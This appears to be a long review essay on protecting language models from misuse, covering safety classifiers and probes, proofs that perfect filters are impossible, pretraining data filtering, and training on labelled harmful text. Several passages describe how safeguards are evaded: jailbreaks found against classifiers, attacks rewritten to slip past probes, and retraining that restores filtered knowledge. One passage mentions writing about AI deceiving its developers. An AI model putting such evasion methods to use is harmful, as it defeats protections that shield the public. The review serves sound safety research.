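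In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts against it, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but one discovery is weak evidence of an improvement over the older system. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four discoveries, and if attempts were independent, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. Comparing the figures of 0.38 and 0.05 also overstates how much the newest design contributed to the fall in refusals since 2025. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, their version of the older system refused 0.073% of traffic, and an intermediate version without probes refused 0.036%.

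### Google's probes for computer attacks

Google DeepMind has used probes to detect requests for help with computer attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied these probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini products. The main difficulty was that prompts to Gemini can run to a million tokens, and training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. But a simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones, because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt and a few suspicious lines among hundreds of pages hardly change an average.

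The selected probe scores each run of ten tokens separately and keeps the highest score. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. Other designs that picked out the highest scores caught more attacks but wrongly flagged far more harmless prompts, including one that flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also tried sending only the uncertain cases to a full language model. This combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. The table compares the selected probe with Anthropic's two systems.

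| System | Protection | Effect on harmless or general traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for chemical weapons (Sharma and colleagues) | Blocked over 95% of new automated attacks | Refusals up 0.38 points on real traffic | 23.7% added to the model's cost |
| Probe plus classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 human attempts | 0.05% of real traffic flagged | 3.5% of the older classifiers' cost |
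| Selected probe (Kramár and colleagues) | Missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks rewritten to evade detection | 0.7% of harmless coding prompts flagged in a test | Less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's cost |

The rows describe different dangers and tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The computing overheads also have different baselines. If the older classifiers in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison added about a quarter to the main model's computation, as Sharma and colleagues' did, the new system adds roughly 1%. An overhead that small is no longer much of an argument against screening. The misses in the last row are a more serious objection, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

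### Choosing a threshold

Choosing a classifier's threshold is hard because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest would stop 95 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct.

The table compares this threshold, in the middle row, with a higher and a lower one, whose rates are also invented.

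| Threshold | Harmful conversations stopped | Harmless conversations blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks 300 more harmless conversations for each additional harmful one stopped, and lowering it from middle to low blocks more than 11,000. Whether the extra blocking is worthwhile depends on the harm. A developer might accept 11,000 interruptions to prevent one person from getting help with a nerve agent, but not to prevent one insult. It also depends on what happens after a block, since some products pass the user to a weaker model instead of ending the conversation.

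Kramár and colleagues made this judgement explicit by choosing the threshold with the lowest weighted total of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. Applying the first two weights to the invented example gives totals of about 100 for the high threshold, 27.5 for the middle one and 30 for the low one, so the middle threshold is slightly better than the low one. If missed attacks had a weight of 10 instead, the low threshold would be best. The best threshold therefore depends on a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is, and improving the classifier cannot settle that judgement.

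### What screening leaves in place

A classifier can block a harmful reply, but it doesn't remove the model's ability to write one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) object that safeguards added after pretraining leave dangerous abilities in the base model, where attackers can still reach them. They also argue that even classifiers fall to jailbreaks that take little effort to find. That second claim seems too broad for Anthropic's latest system, since 1,736 hours of attacks achieved little against it. But expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

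Screening also offers no protection once a model's weights are public, because users can run the model without the classifier or probe. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A classifier on a closed model may therefore mainly delay access to some dangerous abilities, unless developers of open models find a protection that still works after release.

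The other difficulty is that a conversation often doesn't show what the user intends. Kramár and colleagues tested their probe on harmless questions that resemble requests for help with an attack, such as how hackers exploited a software flaw in a well-known data breach. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of these questions, almost ten times its rate on coding prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14%, so the problem isn't confined to small probes. Judging a whole conversation may give more evidence of purpose, but influence spread over many turns can do harm even if no single message looks objectionable.

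### What the formal results prove

Several researchers have used mathematics to ask whether a perfect filter could exist. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that must decide whether a program written by a model would behave in a forbidden way. They apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide this correctly for every possible program. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect viruses as a sign that the practical problem is also hard.

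Their other result covers replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can re-express any reply exactly as a user asks, and that the user may be able to recover the original by a method that the filter does not account for. It also assumes that a reply is forbidden whenever its recipient could recover forbidden content from it. Any reply might then carry forbidden content, so a consistent filter must allow everything or block everything. The conclusion follows, but the assumptions are demanding. Real models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, and a company can accept some risk instead of treating every text as suspect. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating screening as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, because security engineers are used to managing risks that they cannot eliminate.

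*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The paper also proves that for any model, there is another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful replies from the first model's replies. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

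Both proofs use purpose-built models to show that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that these models behave in contrived ways. They defend the approach by noting that supposedly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. Their theorems concern filters without access to a model's internal activity, so they leave open whether probes of the kind that Anthropic and Google use will work.

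*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, if a model could produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can give the right answer for every text in a finite time. A perfect filter would itself be such a program, and any such program would serve as a perfect filter. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not. For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

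Infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny share of all texts, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem gives no minimum for the average error rate, so it is compatible with Anthropic's low refusal figures. It rules out a guarantee that a system will never produce anything harmful, where "harmful" refers to a text's meaning or effect. They recommend that such requirements instead state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and kind of attacker. They also find that exact enforcement is sometimes possible for actions. If a developer can list the forbidden actions, a monitor that observes each step of a running program and can stop it will enforce the list perfectly. This supports Li and Zhao's proposal to check an agent's permissions outside the model.

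## The case for filtering the training data

Data filtering is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, whereas refusal training and screening leave it there and try to control who can get it. Its supporters argue that no prompt can extract what a model never learned. A jailbreak may get a model to repeat a laboratory procedure from a paper in its training data, but a model trained without that paper and others like it would have to work out the procedure or guess. The protection also remains when the weights are released. If the filtering worked, someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals gets a compliant model that still lacks the dangerous knowledge.

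Rathi and Radford argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has learned it. If they are right, filtering should do better than other methods on the second test of removal, which is whether the pattern returns under further training. The practical difficulty is finding the dangerous text among hundreds of millions of documents without discarding much useful text.

### Keeping dangerous biology out of a model

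O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, varying only the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. They trained the baseline model on all of the text and the others on filtered text, repeating text or adding replacements to reach the same number of tokens.

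The keyword list came from 15,231 scientific papers on subjects relevant to biological weapons. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper and checked that each term was relevant by itself. A further cut left 6,178 terms. On labelled test documents the list had a recall of 98%, but its precision was only 44% when the test included ordinary web pages. A random sample of the terms includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which helps to explain the low precision. The strong filter discarded every page with at least two terms from the list, or about one page in twelve.

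The researchers trained the weaker filter's classifier, which keeps harmless pages from being removed, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other forms. Using both stages throughout increased training computation by 0.83%. About 70% of that increase came from preparing the classifier and its examples, and the rest from running it.

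The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Its questions are harmless and serve as a proxy for more dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four options gave a score of 46%, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together. Software computes the probability that the model gives to each answer separately, adjusts for length and picks the most likely one. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

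| Filter | Multiple choice (%) | Options hidden (%) | Average on general benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Keyword list in both stages of training (strong filter) | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Keyword list first, list plus classifier in the final stage | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |
| List plus classifier in both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of the baseline's advantage over guessing, though some of that may reflect skill at eliminating wrong answers rather than knowledge of biology. To check whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unfamiliar with the format, the researchers gave one of them and the baseline extra practice on multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, and the gap between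 them remained.

Filtering did little damage to scores on the general benchmarks. The strong filter lowered the average by half a point and the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The apparent gains from the other filters come almost entirely from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The filtered models scored between 47% and 54% on that test. It is safer to conclude that these benchmarks showed no clear general loss than that filtering improved the models.

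Circuit breaking, the post-training method that disrupts the processing of harmful material, did about as well as filtering on these tests. It lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, and the other scores slightly less. A developer who cared only about ordinary use would therefore have little reason to filter. Filtering's advantage appeared when the researchers altered the models' weights.

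### Training the knowledge back in

In the main attack, the researchers tried to reteach each model the removed subjects by training it twice on a collection of 24,453 papers about them, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as earlier post-training defences, which had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

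A second experiment trained the models further on harmless encyclopedia text. Companies often train open models on their own documents, and a safeguard should survive that. The filtered models' scores on the biology tests did not change, while circuit breaking quickly became ineffective. This result may be more informative than the attack, because the encyclopedia text was not about the removed subjects and so probably did not teach the circuit-broken model the missing answers. More likely, that model still contained them, whereas the filtered models had little to recover.

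It is unclear how much protection 10,000 steps provides. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dataset about real weapons would need rarer expertise. But the biology papers used in their own attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. The cost of data is a bigger obstacle for unpublished know-how, but a model is also less likely to learn that from the web.

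*DETER* (2026) found that much less training could undo filtering. It tested models with up to 1.03 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. With a different method, which trains the model against medical text during pretraining, reaching that level took 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.010% of the amount used in pretraining.

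The two studies measured different things. Average loss on medical papers can fall once a model has picked up the vocabulary and style of medical writing, but answering a question about a particular mutation requires knowing a specific fact. Familiarity may also affect the results of O'Brien and colleagues' tests. They rewrote the biology papers to contain false information and added them to the final stage of a filtered model's training, hoping to make its ignorance last longer. Instead, the false papers often raised the model's scores. The researchers suspect that the text had made the model familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions. How long filtering appears to last therefore depends heavily on whether the test measures knowledge of specific facts or general familiarity with the subject.

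### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering can remove facts from a model without removing its ability to use a document that contains them. To test this, the same team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question from each. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the baseline did well, but models with circuit breaking did badly.

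Combining the methods therefore protects against more kinds of attack than filtering alone, but no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. This weakness matters because many assistants can search the web, so a model trained without information about a pathogen may still be able to find a paper about it in seconds.

The researchers reply that a person with the same search tool could read the paper without the model. That is a good answer when one abstract answers one question, but it is less convincing when a model compares dozens of papers, explains the jargon and works out why an experiment failed, because a novice might not manage that even with every paper available. The test did not measure this kind of help. Rathi and Radford point out that a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject writes more about it, which partly compensates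 by giving a classifier more evidence.

The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give trusted virologists the filtered model with access to a database of the removed material, and give everyone else the model alone. A model that looks facts up may still be less useful to the virologists than one that learned the field in training.

### A one-third reduction at Anthropic

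In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, one on unfiltered text and the other on text that a classifier had approved. In their main result, accuracy on weapons-related questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction in harmful capability.

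The percentage comes from subtracting the 25% that a model would score by guessing:

remaining capability = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about one third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing is reasonable, since a model with no knowledge would still get that score. But the absolute drop is 2.9 percentage points.

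A simple model of test-taking shows how little was at stake. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, so that

accuracy = k + 0.25(1 − k)

The unfiltered model would then have learned 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model 7.7%. Filtering removed a third of a small amount of knowledge, and the result does not show what filtering would do to a model that had learned most of the answers. The size of the reduction is also uncertain. If the reported margins of ±0.4 points are standard errors, it could easily be 28% or 39%.

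At the same threshold, the researchers found no significant drop in performance in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. More aggressive filtering damaged chemistry and biology first. The researchers chose this threshold from a range they tried, so it may be a favourable one.

### Why the best classifier did not make the best filter

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding the harmful documents. They ranked most of them by F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

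F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about harmful content, which scored 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running the larger model over the whole training collection would have cost too much, so the team scanned it with the small model and tried adding the large one as a second step. The successful filter used only the small model. With the two-step filter, accuracy on the weapons questions was slightly higher than with no filtering.

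The likely explanation is the choice of documents used for ranking. The team had no labelled web pages, so it had a model answer questions and used the answers as test documents. The harmful documents were answers to questions about weapons, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary questions about chemistry and biology. Real pages are harder to sort, because a history of chemical warfare may contain one useful technical paragraph, and a safety manual may explain which mixtures to avoid. A classifier can separate the two sets of answers and still misjudge pages like these. Chen and colleagues also suspect that harm is too nuanced to define in a short prompt, but that a fine-tuned classifier can learn the distinctions from examples.

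Filters are expensive to improve because developers have to train another model to find out what it learns from the filtered text. They can test a new classifier on a fixed set of documents in minutes, but the score may not predict what a model will learn from the text that passes.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. One of the web pages that Rathi and Radford used describes a hydroponic greenhouse and mentions that the sterile conditions reduce the risk of *E. coli* and salmonella. Discarding the page to remove that medical remark would also remove the text about gardening. But if the filter keeps many such pages, a model can learn from the fragments left in them. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents that occasionally quoted a sentence of French, learned some basic French.

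Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens. They used medicine as the subject to remove, because their models were too small to show measurable knowledge of real weapons, and they tried to preserve biology, its nearest neighbour. Their simpler method, masking, changes which tokens count in the pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/M) Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 if token t is medical and 1 otherwise, and M is the number of tokens for which mₜ is 1. Training never rewards the model for predicting a medical token, but the model still receives those tokens as context for later ones and can learn something from them. The stricter method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. This hides the medical content but makes the text less coherent.

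To label the tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They chose 600 features associated with medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600. In a phrase such as "insert the catheter", this should remove all three words instead of only the last. Because the procedure was too slow for the whole collection, the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier. It uses the words before and after each token, since "virus" may refer to influenza or to malicious software.

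They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they compared token filtering with document filtering, varying the strictness of each to discard between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused what Rathi and Radford call a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The measure compares two amounts of training:

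slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

With token removal, the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute, and the ratio doesn't measure how much less the model knew. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 19% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss about 56% higher. Token removal is still clearly better in this example, but by less than the difference between 30 and 7,000 might lead a reader to expect.

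The larger figure probably also involves some extrapolation. In this kind of training, the amount of text grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, so compute grows with the square of its size. By that estimate, the largest model in the study used at most about 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series, so its loss would have to be estimated by extending the trend.

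The models' answers give more direct evidence. On two collections of medical examination questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. An automatic judge rated the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions between 10 and 20 times less correct than the baseline's. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another answered that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A model without medical knowledge can be confidently wrong, so a developer would still have to train it to decline such questions, which token-filtered models can learn to do.

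Scores in other sciences and in the humanities did not noticeably fall, but biology scores fell slightly. A developer would expect this loss, because biology shares most of its vocabulary and ideas with the removed field.

The study also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a chosen subject. The researchers retrained each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered baseline. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. Before retraining, the RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss dropped almost as soon as retraining began. Tests run only before retraining would therefore have wrongly ranked RMU as the most effective method.

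### Scale, proxies and cost

These experiments used small models, and theory gives little guidance about larger ones. The largest with a stated size were *Deep Ignorance*'s, at 6.9 billion parameters; Chen and colleagues call theirs only "medium". Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford increased the size of their models. But larger models also learn more from each example, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable one might acquire a dangerous ability from a few passages that the filter misses. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described it as unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. It also asked whether models could assemble dangerous abilities from individually harmless documents, which a filter that checks each document separately would not catch.

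Filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford randomly reversed even a modest number of their classifier's decisions. A stricter threshold partly compensated for these errors, because it removed nearly all the medical text and still left enough other text for a large model to learn from. But stricter filters also lowered performance in all areas, so a stricter threshold works best for a developer with plenty of spare text and compute.

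The choice of subject may also make the method look more effective than it is. Medicine is a broad field with a distinctive vocabulary, whereas the details that matter for a weapon are a small part of biology, chemistry and engineering, and may appear in papers written for peaceful purposes. O'Brien and colleagues studied a subject closer to the real danger, but their keyword list came from a collection that includes the papers on which the test questions were based. A developer trying to prevent real attacks would not know an attacker's questions in advance.

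The tests mostly measure recall. A model can pick the right answer about a virus but be unable to plan an experiment, or fail the question and still help someone who already has the facts. Only Rathi and Radford also scored free-form answers, and those were to consumer health questions. None of the three studies measured whether filtering makes a person using the model less able to carry out a dangerous task.

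Filtering takes little computation, but a further difficulty is that a company must repeat pretraining to correct thoroughly for anything its filter missed. One run at the scale of the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took about 15,600 processor-hours. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining run of 21.9 days on 6,144 processors, or about 3.2 million processor-hours. No developer will repeat a run of that size every time someone identifies another dangerous paper.

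The opposite mistake, filtering out too much, is easier to correct because the developer can train the finished model further on the missing text. Rathi and Radford suggest using this approach in dual-use fields, with a filtered model for the public and one with the knowledge restored for approved users. They estimate that adding the knowledge back would be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. That gap depends on how much more data and computing power the developer has, and *DETER* suggests it could be small for some kinds of knowledge. Approval would also have to be available to the people who need it, including students and researchers without a well-known institution behind them.

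### What developers disclose

Many leading developers filter their training data in some way, but outsiders have had little way to judge how well. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues observed that several companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they evaluated the result. Chen and colleagues describe their method and its effects in some detail, but they report an experiment and do not say whether Anthropic used the filter for a released Claude model.

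Reflection AI is more specific about Beam, its first open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed sexual and other not-safe-for-work material, sensitive personal information, and duplicates, the last partly to reduce memorisation. It says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which implies that Beam's did not. The report does not state how much text the safety filters removed or compare Beam with an unfiltered version. Beam therefore does not test the *Deep Ignorance* approach at a larger scale, although it is about 70 times the size of those models.

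Beam shows how much specialist knowledge an openly released model can now contain. It chose exactly the right set of statements on 52% of 107 text questions about practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether a model can help someone complete laboratory work. But it covers the sort of knowledge that filtering is meant to reduce, and openly released models gain the most from filtering.

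The company nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as limited. It judges a release by how much risk it adds beyond that of comparable open models, and one of those, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% on the same virology questions. By that standard, a developer that filters when others don't may remove useful biology knowledge from its model and prevent little harm, because an attacker can download a different model. Filtering would protect much more if most developers of open models did it.

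## The case for keeping harmful text in and teaching the model to recognise it

Developers filter biology papers out of the training data to keep a model from learning certain facts. When they filter out abuse and deceit, they want the model to behave well, and ignorance may not achieve that. Some researchers think a model trained on few examples of abuse or deceit represents it poorly and so cannot reliably recognise or avoid it, much as a person who has never heard a slur may repeat it without knowing what it means. They would keep much of the harmful text, often labelled or rewritten, and use the model's knowledge of it to steer the model away from it.

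*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), an early study, supports part of this view. The researchers removed web pages with high toxicity scores from the Perspective API and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. The models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The strictest filter kept 61% of the text and lowered average performance on question-answering tests by 2.7%. Having less text to learn from may explain that loss, but it can't explain why average performance rose by 1.7% when the researchers instead removed the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores. Models trained after this removal were also the best at identifying toxicity.

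### Adding toxic text to make toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify afterwards. They start from evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions in the space of their activations. A network usually has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap. The Harvard team measures the overlap for a concept i as

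entanglement(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of the two concepts, each with length 1. The entanglement is 0 if a direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another or points the opposite way. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical language. Pushing the activations 10 units either way along the toxicity direction also moves them 8 units along the medical one, so making the model less toxic would disturb what it writes about medicine.

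This should affect rare concepts most. The researchers trained a toy network with four dimensions to represent 12 sequences. The most evenly spread directions possible would have an entanglement of √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43, but the directions the network learned averaged about 0.8. Sequences that were rare in training were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples of them.

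They then pretrained a small open model, Olmo-1B, on mixtures of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, without removing any of the clean text. Linear probes detected toxic statements about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model with the most 4chan text than in the model with none. The number of highly accurate probes also rose.

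Those accurate probes are useful for activation steering, which shifts some of a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens. They compared steering with other treatments on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 100, and loss on ordinary web text measured damage to general ability. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model trained on clean text and the second is for the model trained with 10% 4chan posts.

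| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
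| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Before treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after DPO, which is closer to the preference training that commercial models receive.

The 4chan model also offered a better trade-off between toxicity and general ability. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score to 16.3 and barely changed its loss, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, and its loss rose by 0.28. Strong steering almost eliminated the 4chan model's toxicity but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct next token fell from about 7.3% to 4.0%. The 4chan posts by themselves did little harm to general ability. The MMLU score was 31.2% with none and 32.1% with 10%, and the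 average on eight other benchmarks fell by a point.

When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, steering worked less well, though the result was still less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. It may be much lower for a commercial model, whose training data may contain enough abuse for the model to represent it clearly even after a filter has removed most of it. The clean model in this study learned from about 20 billion tokens, while Beam learned from more than 1,000 times as many. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests to the clean model and 38.5% to the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

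### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

Training on raw forum posts is a crude way to teach a model about abuse, because nothing in the posts marks them as abusive. Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, proposed labelling bad text instead of deleting it. In conditional pretraining, software scores passages by how well they fit human preferences and attaches a label to each. The model then learns to predict

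p(xₜ | label, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A model trained on text labelled good or bad learns what kind of text follows each label, and the developer then supplies the good label when the model is used. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Pretraining* that this method made models with around 100 million parameters less toxic than fine-tuning did.

Labels work better on some benchmarks than on others. Li and colleagues tested another team's similar method, which puts a sentence before each training passage saying whether the passage is toxic. When the prompt included the non-toxic label, the model scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the ordinary clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts it scored 30.1, hardly better than the ordinary model's 31.2.

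Maini and colleagues combined labels with rewriting when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Two classifiers rated each text for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher rating because they preferred false alarms to misses. A language model then rewrote texts rated 1 to 3 to add context, using forms such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One original web page shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, with almost no comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how racism led to it.

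The researchers turned texts rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They also turned the dialogues into short educational articles about the moral issue. The model was therefore trained on refusals, and the reasons for them, during pretraining instead of only afterwards.

The team labelled unsafe passages by scattering a special warning token through them, at 5% of positions. When the finished model writes, a search procedure keeps several possible continuations and estimates how likely the warning token is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest estimates and continues with the most probable of the rest.

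All the models then had the same post-training, including refusal training. After it, the model with the new pretraining data complied with harmful requests only slightly less often than the ordinary model, at 0.7% against 1.6%. The difference grew when the researchers fine-tuned both models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that contains nothing harmful. According to the charts of Maini and colleagues, the ordinary model's rate rose to 38.8% and the other's to 23.0%, or 8.3% with the search procedure. The timing of the labels also mattered, since the rate after the mathematics training was about 30% when the team introduced the warning token only during fine-tuning.

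The researchers also added the changes one at a time, again measuring compliance after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8 |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6 |
| The above, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The above, plus moral education | 23.0 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model never trained on unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but their filter kept only text with the lowest possible harm rating, so the result is weak evidence about filters that remove only the worst pages. The models were also tested after further training, so the result may reflect how well refusals lasted rather than how the models would have behaved on release.

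The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but its chart shows a gain of 2.1 points from that step, compared with 10.2 from rewriting and 8.5 from refusals. (The text gives a final rate of 20.0%, which would still make moral education the smallest of the three steps.) Much of the improvement may therefore come from practising refusals earlier and more often rather than from understanding harm better. Standard benchmark scores were similar, and over-refusal did not increase on a test of 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

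### Stories about well-behaved and misbehaving AI

Human writing also contains a lot about AI, from films about murderous computers to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. If a model has learned to continue such writing, telling it that it is an AI assistant might make it behave like the AI it has read about. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included better-quality material.

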